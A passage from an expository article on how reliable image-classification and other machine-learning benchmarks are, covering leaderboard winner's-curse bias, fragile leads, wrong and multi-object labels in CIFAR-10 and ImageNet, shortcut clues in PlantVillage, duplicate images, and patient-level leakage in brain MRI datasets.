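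Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough because the 0.9-point estimate applies to the later leaders, not to each earlier record holder. When the researchers tested the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half, it reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

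These are language benchmarks, so the sizes of the corrections do not carry over to image datasets, but the mathematics does. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. It also depends on how close the competing scores are, so a near-ceiling score is not suspect merely because it is high. On a benchmark of 114 customer-service tasks, the leader scored 98.25%, and the correction was only 0.18 points because none of its six rivals was close.

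Companies can also exploit the curse deliberately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that entering several versions of a model and keeping the best tended to favour large companies on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes.

### Three checks on a claim to be best

When a paper averages results over several datasets, its readers can check a lead without new experiments. Let $\delta_d$ be the winner's lead over a rival on dataset $d$, negative where the rival did better. The three checks that Oh applied to the ten leaderboards use these leads as follows:

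- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across datasets. Oh requires more than 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of datasets on which the winner is ahead. Oh requires more than 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would cost the winner its lead. Oh requires more than 20%.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one check. Two of the ten leaderboards concern vision. Open VLM uses 29 datasets to test models that interpret pictures and text together, and VBench rates generated videos on 16 qualities. For each check, the table shows the share of comparisons among the top 20 models that failed it.

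| Leaderboard | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open VLM | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |

The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% to 75% across the ten leaderboards. On both vision leaderboards, the most common failure was a lead that depended on a few favourable datasets.

These checks are lenient. On 16 datasets, an effect size of 0.2 corresponds to a *t* statistic of 0.8, far below the value of about 2 that usually counts as significant, so a lead can pass and still be due to chance. But a model that fails may be the right choice for someone who only cares about average performance. Oh accepts that averages help identify good models and objects only to the broader claim of superiority, recommending phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark".

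None of the ten leaderboards ranks image classifiers. The checks also do not work for a paper with one dataset, because spread cannot be calculated from a single lead. Such a paper needs the paired test and several seeds instead. The checks would suit the many papers that report results on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a few medical datasets.

Oh also asks reviewers to reconsider routine requests to "compare with the latest SOTA" because they push authors to chase fragile leads. Reviewers can follow that advice and still demand comparisons with strong, simple baselines, as long as they don't require the new method to win.

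### What competition achieved, and where its protection ends

Before shared benchmarks, two groups could report accuracies on different data and never learn whose method was better. Sculley and colleagues credit fixed training and test sets with allowing exact comparisons and driving very fast progress in computer vision. The top-5 error of the ImageNet winners fell by 11.8 points between 2010 and 2012, equivalent to 5,900 images in a test of 50,000, which is more than seed-picking could plausibly produce. Shared benchmarks have also worked outside computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize for Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose models far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for predicting protein structures.

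Hardt (2025), in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In the essay of the same title, Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have worked, because machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. Hardt says their value lies in how they rank models, since accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another. Even tiny CIFAR-10 was useful, because researchers could test a design on it with little compute before training a larger version on ImageNet.

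Another argument, familiar from the Ladder, is that a community protects its test sets by responding mainly to clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi attribute this argument to Blum and Hardt and to Hardt's later writing.

This protection depends on the size of the improvements, and near the ceiling there is little room for large ones. The table estimates how much luck raises the winner's score when fifty models with the same true accuracy compete, again with a correlation of 0.69. The accuracies come from earlier sections.

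| Benchmark | Accuracy | Errors left | Winner's expected luck, in images | Luck as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.3% | 5,350 | 87 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 50 | 8.8 | 18% |
| Kaggle tumours | 98.5% | 24 | 6.1 | 25% |
| MNIST | 99.87% | 13 | 4.5 | 35% |
| Figshare tumours, typical split | 98.5% | 9 | 3.7 | 41% |

On ImageNet, a one-point improvement is 500 images, almost six times what the winner would be expected to gain by luck. Researchers who respond only to gains that large are well protected against mistaking luck for progress, but the *Xray-Visual* network's lead was only 40 images. On the Figshare images, a new method would have to remove about four of the nine remaining errors just to match what the best of fifty equally good models would gain by luck on average. Even that would be weak evidence of improvement, because the winner gains more than the average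 in many contests.

The number of remaining errors is a better guide than accuracy to where the protection ends. By the same formula, the winner's luck reaches a tenth of the remaining errors when about 150 are left. That happens at an accuracy of about 98.5% on a test of 10,000 images, but at about 91% on a test of 1,600, well before anyone would call the benchmark saturated. Below 150 errors, an improvement must remove a growing share of them to stand out, so a field that waited for clear improvements would accept few new records. Christodoulou and colleagues found a typical published lead of five images in 500 in medical imaging, which suggests that researchers there have not waited.

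## Wrong labels near the top of the scale

Some of the labels used to measure a model's accuracy are wrong. A few dozen wrong labels hardly affect the score of a network that makes thousands of errors. But the best networks make only about 40 errors on CIFAR-10 and 13 on MNIST, roughly as many as there are doubtful labels in those test sets.

### The honest ceiling

If $W$ of a test set's $n$ labels are wrong, a model that always names the true class scores $1 - W/n$. A model can score higher only by giving the wrong recorded answer on some of those $W$ images. A model marked wrong on $E$ images disagrees with at most $E$ of the wrong labels, so it must match at least $W - E$ of them, and each match is a mistake that raises its score.

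For a 2019 study, about 50 people voted on the class of each CIFAR-10 test image. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that the most common vote differs from the recorded label for 0.8% of the 10,000 images. If the voters are right, about 80 labels are wrong, and a model that always gave the correct class would score about 99.2%. The Vision Transformer that scored 99.50% made only 50 errors, so it must have matched at least about 30 of the wrong labels.

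The highest scores since then are about 99.6%. *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification* (2022) reports 99.612% for two models combined, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a very large frozen transformer with one trained layer on top. Each makes about 40 errors, so it must match about 40 of the 80 disputed labels, whereas a model that always agreed with the human majority would match none of them and score lower.

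A model can match a disputed label by luck, without having learned anything improper. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some could plausibly show either of two animals. A model that was right on every undisputed image and guessed at random between two plausible classes on each of the 80 disputed ones would match 40 labels on average and score 99.6%, the same as today's best. Its score would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 images, and the gap between two such models would have a standard deviation of 6.3 images. The two-model ensemble beat the previous record by 0.112 points, or 11 images.

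Guo's experiments are consistent with this. The typical network among 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers matched the dataset's label on about half of the disputed images, although most of the 19 had accuracy well below the record.

The number of wrong labels a model must match to reach a record score depends on what counts as wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a stricter standard. They trained a network and flagged images whose recorded labels looked unlikely given its predictions. They then showed each flagged image to five paid reviewers, with the recorded label and the network's alternative. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three reviewers accepted it. On CIFAR-10 they flagged 275 images and confirmed 54 errors. A majority of reviewers chose the network's alternative for only 18 of those errors,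 and most of the others had no majority.

| Standard for a wrong CIFAR-10 label | Wrong labels | Honest ceiling | Matches required with 50 errors | Matches required with 40 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common of about 50 votes is another class | about 80 | 99.2% | 30 | 40 |
| Fewer than three of five reviewers accept the label | 54 | 99.46% | 4 | 14 |
| Most reviewers choose the network's alternative | 18 | 99.82% | 0 | 0 |

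Northcutt and colleagues checked only flagged images, so 54 and 18 are minimums. Even so, the clear-cut errors alone do not prove that any published model reproduced a wrong label. The argument that record-setting models reproduce wrong labels depends on the ambiguous images, where "wrong" means that most people would have chosen a different label.

MNIST is in a similar position. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 15 wrong labels among its 10,000 test digits, ten of them clear-cut, while the best methods make about 13 errors. In a small medical test set, even a small number of wrong labels can equal a model's error count. If 1.2% of the labels on the 1,600 tumour scans were wrong, that would be 19 labels, as many as model B's errors in the earlier example.

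### One label for a picture of several things

Another problem is that many ImageNet photographs show several of its 1,000 classes but have only one label. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and asked workers whether the resulting pictures contained that class, so a photograph showing several classes got the label used in the search.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images to see how much wrong labels mattered. They compared 19 models and chose six whose combined suggestions covered nearly every label that experts gave to a sample of the images. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged whether each suggested class was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,163 images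 because none of their labels were accepted. The new score, ReaL accuracy, counts a model's answer as right if it matches any accepted label.

By this measure the original labels scored 90.02%. Two networks did slightly better, Noisy Student at 90.55% and BiT-L at 90.54%, so the raters agreed with them a little more often than with the dataset's own labels. Beyer and colleagues also ranked their models by accuracy on the original labels. Each point gained on those labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

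To explain the other half point, they calculated the score of an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that knows every valid label and picks one at random. On images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, which it could do only by learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's collectors tended to record. VGG-16, a network from 2014, already matched it 60.0% of the time.

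Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of ImageNet progress came from exploiting such biases. In a follow-up, they asked raters to judge each model's remaining mistakes. Clear mistakes became steadily rarer as accuracy rose, which shows that another part of the progress was real.

The wrong labels also affected training. The researchers removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with BiT-L's predictions and changed the training objective so that a network could assign several classes to one image. With these changes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 900 epochs rose from 75.9% to 78.5%. Without them, long training had hurt the network's accuracy, perhaps because it had time to fit the wrong labels.

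In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the errors left after such corrections. Top models already scored about 97% on a subset of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image. The researchers reviewed by hand every answer still marked wrong for a few of these models. Nearly half were correct, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. They collected 68 of the obvious mistakes into a test called ImageNet-Major, on which a good model should be nearly perfect but models at the time were far from it.

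Shankar and colleagues had already traced part of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set to single-label scoring. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, scored 315 models on their top $k$ answers, where $k$ is the number of valid labels for the image. This scoring substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between the original ImageNet images and the rebuilt test set, which contains more images showing several objects.

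### ReImageNet

These corrections did not settle which labels are right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier efforts that covered 20%, 40% or all of the validation images. Those efforts kept ImageNet's original class definitions, some of which overlap or do not fit their pictures. In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, which relabels all 50,000 validation images from scratch.

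Seven trained annotators worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep the whole list in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a definition of each class based on what they showed. The class "ear, spike", for example, officially means a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. The annotator then drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once, with on-screen suggestions from an object detector and an image-text model.

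Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped this because the labels then depended on how hard each annotator searched for objects a few dozen pixels across. A second pass, still under way, checks the annotations against suggestions from multimodal language models, which interpret both text and images. Such suggestions proved useful in an earlier trial on difficult images, where annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with them.

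ReImageNet rates about 12% of the original labels as wrong, or 6,036 images. Of these, 2,763 show a single ImageNet class other than the recorded one, 1,387 show several classes but not the recorded one, and 1,886 (3.8% of the whole set) show no ImageNet class at all. It also finds that 33.3% of all images have more than one valid label. Beyer and colleagues found 14.9%, and Shankar and colleagues estimated 30% from a hand-labelled sample. This share evidently depends on how people look for objects, so it is less certain than the decimal suggests.

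Volkov and colleagues then rescored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The table shows five of the models. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 learned from ImageNet's labels in their final training. DINOv3 did not, but here it classifies each image using the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images. SigLIP 2 learned from images with text, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose multimodal language model. The fourth column covers only the 2,763 single-label images whose old label is wrong.

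| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy where the single old label is wrong | Wrong old labels it must have matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 35.6% | about 1,370 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 36.3% | about 1,110 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 35.9% | about 830 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | 42.6% | about 580 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 46.1% | none |

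The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. On the 43,964 images whose old label is valid, EVA-02 is right about 42,570 times by the new labels, so it matched the old label at most that many times. Across all 48,114 images, it matched the old label about 43,940 times. At least 1,370 or so of those matches must therefore be on the 4,150 images whose old label is wrong, so EVA-02 gave the same wrong label on at least about a third of them.

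EVA-02's score hardly moved because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The new labels marked wrong at least 1,370 answers that had counted as correct, and the number they newly marked correct was about 25 higher. GPT-5.4 gained five points because the original labels had seldom given it credit for repeating ImageNet's mistakes and had often marked it wrong for naming another object in the picture.

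The gap between 46.1% and 35.6% is therefore good evidence that the leading supervised models have learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits, but not that GPT-5.4 classifies images better. On single-label images whose old label is right, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. Overall, EVA-02 leads by 13.7 points on the new labels, or about 6,600 images. That is more than the total number of wrongly labelled images, so copying errors cannot explain a lead of that size.

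The comparison on the 2,763 images also favours GPT-5.4 in two ways. The old labels are by definition wrong for these images, so a model trained on such labels is bound to look worse on them. The annotators in the second pass also saw suggestions from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may nudge annotators, even though the annotators did not know which model had made them.

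### Whether corrected labels change rankings

Correcting the labels usually leaves the order of models intact but shrinks some of the leads. In Beyer and colleagues' results, only two pairs of neighbours among 29 models swap places when ReaL accuracy replaces accuracy on the original labels. But Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L falls from 0.83 points to 0.01, or about five images.

Northcutt and colleagues also found the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged after correction. But the order reversed when they ranked the models only on the 1,428 images for which reviewers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet, rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 overall if such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. They suggest that larger networks fit systematic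 labelling errors more closely, though they leave open whether the cause is training, tuning or the change of labels.

The way they selected the images probably exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50 had flagged the images and supplied the alternative labels, which reviewers then confirmed. Networks similar to ResNet-50 would therefore be almost certain to do well on this subset, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. When Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set using suggestions from six varied models, larger ResNets stayed ahead of smaller ones. ResNet-152 scored 84.8% and ResNet-50 scored 82.9%.

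ReImageNet changed the order more, but only among models trained in different ways. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 kept the top two places. EfficientNetV2, which had also trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from third to fifth, and DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh. All three versions of SigLIP moved up. Before correction, these five models were within 2.2 points of one another, a much larger gap than the margin of most published records. Comparing two CNNs trained by the same recipe is safer, because both have learned the same labelling habits and the errors affect them about equally.

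### Tests made of images that models get wrong

When a benchmark saturates, researchers often build a harder one from the images that current models still misclassify, a selection rule Guo calls a failure screen. An image counts as misclassified whenever the model's answer differs from the recorded label, so the screen collects mislabeled images as well as images the models get wrong.

Guo measured how often the labels on ImageNet's validation images are wrong, using ReImageNet as the standard and excluding the 2% of images its annotators were unsure about. Of the rest, 11.1% have a wrong label. One ResNet-50 gets a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels fail on 1,892 images, and 61% of those have a wrong label. By the ReaL labels, the share of wrong labels is 15.7% among all images and 69% among those that all 66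 classifiers fail on.

Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that pass the screen and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that pass it. The share of wrong labels among the images that remain is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

For the 66 classifiers, $f$ is 3.75% and $c$ is about 21%, which gives 61%. Most images with wrong labels do not pass the screen, because at least one of the 66 networks predicts the same wrong label. But only about 1.6% of correctly labelled images pass, because at least one network usually classifies them correctly. A stricter screen removes correctly labelled images much faster than wrongly labelled ones. Each time Guo halved the number of remaining images by adding models, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.34.

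Some of the remaining, correctly labelled images are not hard either. Another 26% of the 1,892 show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11%, or about 200 images, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models could name, and these are the images to use in a hard test. The earlier evidence that networks share errors is also limited, since some of the shared errors are mistakes in the labels.

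The effect is stronger than Guo's formula predicts when models are close to the ceiling. Guo fitted a curve to the ImageNet screens and applied it to CIFAR-10, where it greatly underestimated the share of wrong labels in the strictest screens. Groups of the best classifiers, which used pretrained backbones, had only 13 to 36 images that every member got wrong, and about half of those were mislabelled (seven of 13 in one case). These networks misclassify so few correctly labelled images that wrong labels make up a large share of the errors they have in common.

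### Why ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A differ

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from seven datasets related to ImageNet. Its makers kept an image if CLIP, a model trained on images and text, failed on all 324 zoomed crops of it. Guo matched about half of the images to their originals in ImageNet and checked them against ReImageNet. For 32% of these, none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts describes anything ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture. For the other sources, one volunteer labelled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of those labels wrong.

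ImageNet-A has 7,500 web photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which a ResNet-50 got wrong on ten different crops. The same volunteer reached a decision on 140 of 200 sampled images and judged 10% of those labels wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so Guo finds no measurable excess of wrong labels. This evidence is thin because the volunteer marked the other 60 images as unclear, and if all their labels were wrong, the rate would be 37%. Volkov and colleagues had estimated from the agreement of two strong models that at least 5.8% of the labels are wrong.

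For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of a single object from the images that passed the screen. This step removes most wrong labels, whatever the screen lets through. The ImageNet-Hard paper also reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels, and estimates that 14.7% of the rest were still wrong. But the dataset relies largely on labels from older datasets. ReaL labels are accepted as additional answers, yet for 93% of the matched images only the original label counts. For 39% of those images, ReaL's raters had rejected every suggested class, including the original one.

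The screens also differed. The ResNet-50 that screened images for ImageNet-A chose only among that dataset's 200 classes, so it could not make the many confusions that involve ImageNet's other 800. Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's own validation images of the 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had a wrong label, far below the 60% that the curve predicts for so strict a screen. When the network could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% passed and 28% of those had a wrong label, close to the prediction. Limiting the classes therefore let fewer images through without raising the share of wrong labels. The finished ImageNet-A has a lower share still, 10%. Selection by hand is the most likely reason, though its images also came from elsewhere.

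Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changes models' scores more than their ranking. Guo first added ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers, which raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. That scoring still gives credit for matching wrong original labels. Guo then accepted only the classes ReImageNet found, on the 4,767 images where it found any, and the same model's score on those images rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became right, while 13% of those previously marked right became wrong because they had matched classes not in the picture. Under this stricter scoring, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93. The faulty labels would do little to mislead a user choosing among models several points apart, but a new record of a few tenths of a point would need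 corrected labels.

Guo also tried building a hard test with verified labels. Of the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, 444 show only the recorded class according to both relabellings. Thirty-six models not used in the selection scored 22% on the full 5,735 and 44% on the 444. The verified test still leaves ample room for improvement, but with only 444 images, a score of 44% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

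## Copied images and irrelevant clues in the data

A model can give the right answer for a correctly labelled image and still lack the ability the benchmark is meant to test. One cause is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model through the training data, usually because a test image has a copy there or shows the same patient as a training image. The model then only needs to recognise something it has seen before. Another cause is a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the task, such as the lighting in photos of diseased leaves.

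### Eight pixels of background

PlantVillage, a collection of crop-leaf photographs, is a well-studied case of shortcut learning. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained a CNN on it and reported 99.35% accuracy on held-out images but 31% on pictures from other online collections. They expected a larger and more varied collection to solve the problem. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, suspected a fault in the collection itself that more pictures would not fix.

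PlantVillage's photographers laid each leaf on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with one camera, on sunny or cloudy days. If they photographed most leaves with one disease on the same afternoon, a model could identify that disease from the light alone.

Noyan tested this by keeping only eight pixels of each picture, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides, which show background and no leaf. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was trained on these pixels from 80% of the pictures and then classified the rest. It got 49.0% right, against 2.6% for random guessing among 38 classes. The same procedure on MNIST, where the edges of the pictures are uniform, gave 11.7% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing.

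Noyan attributes the result mainly to capture bias, the traces that the camera, the light and the photographer's habits leave on a picture. These traces affect the leaf as well as the background, so cutting out the background does not remove them. To show this, Noyan trained a classifier on a single number for each picture, its blur. It scored 11.7% on whole pictures, 10.8% on backgrounds and 10.0% on leaves alone. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the classes differ in size. Always guessing the largest class, which has at least 3,209 pictures, would score 6% or more. The eight-pixel result is far above any such baseline.

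The experiment shows that the clue exists but doesn't show whether CNNs rely on it. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds, their network's score fell by less than one point. The network could have been relying on disease symptoms or on traces of how the photos were taken that remained in the image of the leaf.

Adding pictures to a dataset can even create new shortcuts. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 contained only field photographs and 28 only laboratory ones. A network could rule out many wrong answers by recognizing whether a photograph was taken in a field or a laboratory.

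PlantVillage is still a standard dataset. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, cite a 2024 survey in which 67 of 160 studies used it. They trained an EfficientNet-B0 on a 15-class subset and tested it on three versions of 3,109 images. It scored 98.97% on the originals, 96.62% with the background blacked out, and 23.58% with the leaf blacked out. Random guessing would score 6.7%, and always naming the largest class would score about 15.5%.

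This result is much milder than Noyan's, but the final stage of training had mixed ordinary photographs with leaves on black or random backgrounds, so the 23.58% comes from a network already trained to ignore backgrounds. The leaf masks were also rough. Molhi and colleagues identified leaves by colour, and they acknowledge that leaf outlines may have survived in the background pictures. Discoloured patches of diseased leaf may have survived too, and if so, part of the 23.58% came from real symptoms.

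Other collections have similar clues. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites a study in which classifiers beat chance on patches of mostly background in six of eight agricultural image datasets. It also cites evidence that models classify some ImageNet pictures correctly with the object removed.

### Copies in CIFAR

CIFAR's images come from a much larger collection gathered automatically from the web, where the same photograph often appears several times. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for images with copies in both the training and test sets. They trained a small CNN and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, until 20 in a row showed different scenes. They counted as duplicates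 exact copies, differently processed versions of the same photograph, and images so alike that the difference is noticeable only at a second glance.

In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a copy in the training set and another 39 had a copy elsewhere in the test set, for a total of 3.25%. In CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the total was 10%. The share depends on what counts as a copy, and Recht and colleagues had put it at 8% for CIFAR-10. A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a copy in the training set, compared with a 5.3% error rate on the whole test set.

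Barz and Denzler replaced the copies with new pictures from the same source and retested six CNNs. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking on CIFAR-100 stayed the same, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks, whose error rates had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places.

Memorisation explains only part of the rise in error. The ResNet made 526 errors on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 577 on the new one, which differs in only 325 images. It must therefore have misclassified at least 51 of the replacements, or 16%, but at most 5.4% of the images that stayed. The replacements were about three times as hard as the rest. If they had been equally hard, the error rate would have risen by only about 0.18 points instead of 0.51.

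Even that smaller figure is 18 images, which is large compared with the 40 to 50 errors the best CIFAR-10 networks make. Barz and Denzler also note that all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so copies may have put smaller networks at a disadvantage and kept good small networks from being published.

Results from larger datasets are more reassuring. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-copies of training images from several test sets barely changed the networks' scores.

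### Slices of the same brain

Medical images can leak information between the training and test sets even when no image is copied. An MRI scan of the head is a three-dimensional volume, and researchers often cut it into flat slices so that a CNN designed for photographs can process them. Each person then contributes many similar images. If researchers assign slices to the training and test sets at random, most people will have slices in both.

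In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained the same CNNs on the same scans with both kinds of split to measure the effect. The table shows the results for one of their three networks, a version of VGG-16, in separating patients from healthy people.

| Task and dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66.0% | 94.2% |
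| Alzheimer's, subsets of OASIS | 34 | 54.4% | 99.2% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 70.1% | 95.3% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48.2% | 94.0% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 53.4% | 95.9% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues randomly labelled each person as patient or healthy. A network can do better than 50% on such labels only by recognising the person. When the data were split by slice, the three networks scored between 94% and 96%, about as high as with the true diagnoses.

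Leakage inflated accuracy more in smaller datasets. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy fell with the correct split and rose with the leaky one. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily even with the correct split, so better training might have raised those scores and narrowed the gap. They cite a study of 666 people in which accuracy was 79% with the correct split and up to 100% with a leaky one.

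Published results fit this pattern. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and rated the risk of leakage in each. The 27 low-risk studies, which explicitly split their data by person, had a mean accuracy of 78.5%. The 11 with unclear methods averaged 91.3%, and the six high-risk studies 97.1%. The groups also differ in data and task, so the 19-point gap between the low-risk and high-risk studies does not isolate the effect of leakage as well as Yagis and colleagues' experiment does.

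Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for rigour: splitting data by person, testing on an independent dataset, and controlling for influences such as age, sex and scanner type. Practice seems to be improving, as the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, although the earlier period has only three studies. By the same criteria, Zuniga and colleagues' comparison of ten Alzheimer's networks belongs in the high-risk group, because it split its data by slice rather than by person.

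Many papers don't report how they split their images. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed used slices or patches of scans, and few of those reported a split by person. Nathea and colleagues found patient-level separation in 4 of 20 studies on Alzheimer's disease, 8 of 20 on Parkinson's disease and 10 of 20 on brain tumours.

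Leakage does not explain every implausible score. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate a study that reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. The replication came much closer to the original when slices from the same person were on both sides of the split, but even then its median accuracy was only 84%.

### The brain-tumour audit

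*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) audits the public brain-tumour images, where copies, shared patients and shortcuts occur together. The team set out to test how well networks trained on one collection perform on another, but found that one collection contained most of the other.

The Kaggle collection merges three older ones. Most of its tumour images come from Figshare and SARTAJ, and all its images of healthy brains come from Br35H. Vangala and colleagues audited the Kaggle collection, SARTAJ and a set of 253 images, with a collection of children's chest X-rays as a control. They looked for contamination in three layers and measured each one without a trained tumour classifier.

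The duplicate layer consists of test images with a near-copy in the training set. To find them, Vangala and colleagues shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the pixel values so that their squares summed to 1. Multiplying two such images pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives their correlation, which is 1 for identical images and does not change with overall brightness or contrast. They counted pairs with a correlation of 0.98 or more as copies.

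By this rule, 460 of the 1,600 Kaggle test images (28.8%) have a near-copy in training. With a threshold of 0.995 the count is still 432, so the result depends little on the exact threshold. The control has no copies. Perceptual hashing, a common way to find copies, reduces each picture to a short code that summarises its coarse pattern. It flagged 93% of the control's test images as copies, because all chest X-rays look alike at that level of detail.

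SARTAJ is worse, with 88 of its 394 test images byte-for-byte identical to a training image. The Kaggle collection also contains 82.9% of SARTAJ, so a team that trains on Kaggle images and reports SARTAJ as an independent test is mostly testing on images from the same collection.

Patient-level overlap occurs when a test image comes from a patient who also appears in training. The Kaggle files don't include patient identities, but the Figshare files do, so Vangala and colleagues matched the Kaggle images to their Figshare originals. They could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. None of the healthy images matched, as expected, because they came from a different source.

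The Figshare dataset has about 13 slices from each patient, so a random split almost inevitably puts slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets. In an 80:20 split, the chance that a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has none of the other 12 in training is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Several published studies split Figshare images randomly, so they tested their networks almost entirely on patients whose slices were also in the training set.

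A classifier can use an image's source as a shortcut because the healthy images all come from one collection and the tumour images from others. Anything that reveals the source of a file therefore also predicts the diagnosis. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees on file metadata alone, using the picture's dimensions and proportions, file size, colour mode and JPEG compression settings, none of which describes anatomy.

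The reported scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of each class that a model gets right, so a common class cannot dominate. The metadata classifier separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing gives 0.5. On the four-class task it reached 0.652, where guessing gives 0.25. Adding a few summaries of overall brightness raised these scores to 0.966 and 0.830.

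### Nine networks on the same images

Vangala and colleagues then trained nine architectures on the Kaggle training images, three times each with different seeds. They tested every network on the official test set, on that set without the 460 copies, and on the 559 SARTAJ images left after they removed those also in the Kaggle collection. The table gives balanced accuracies averaged over the seeds. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers.

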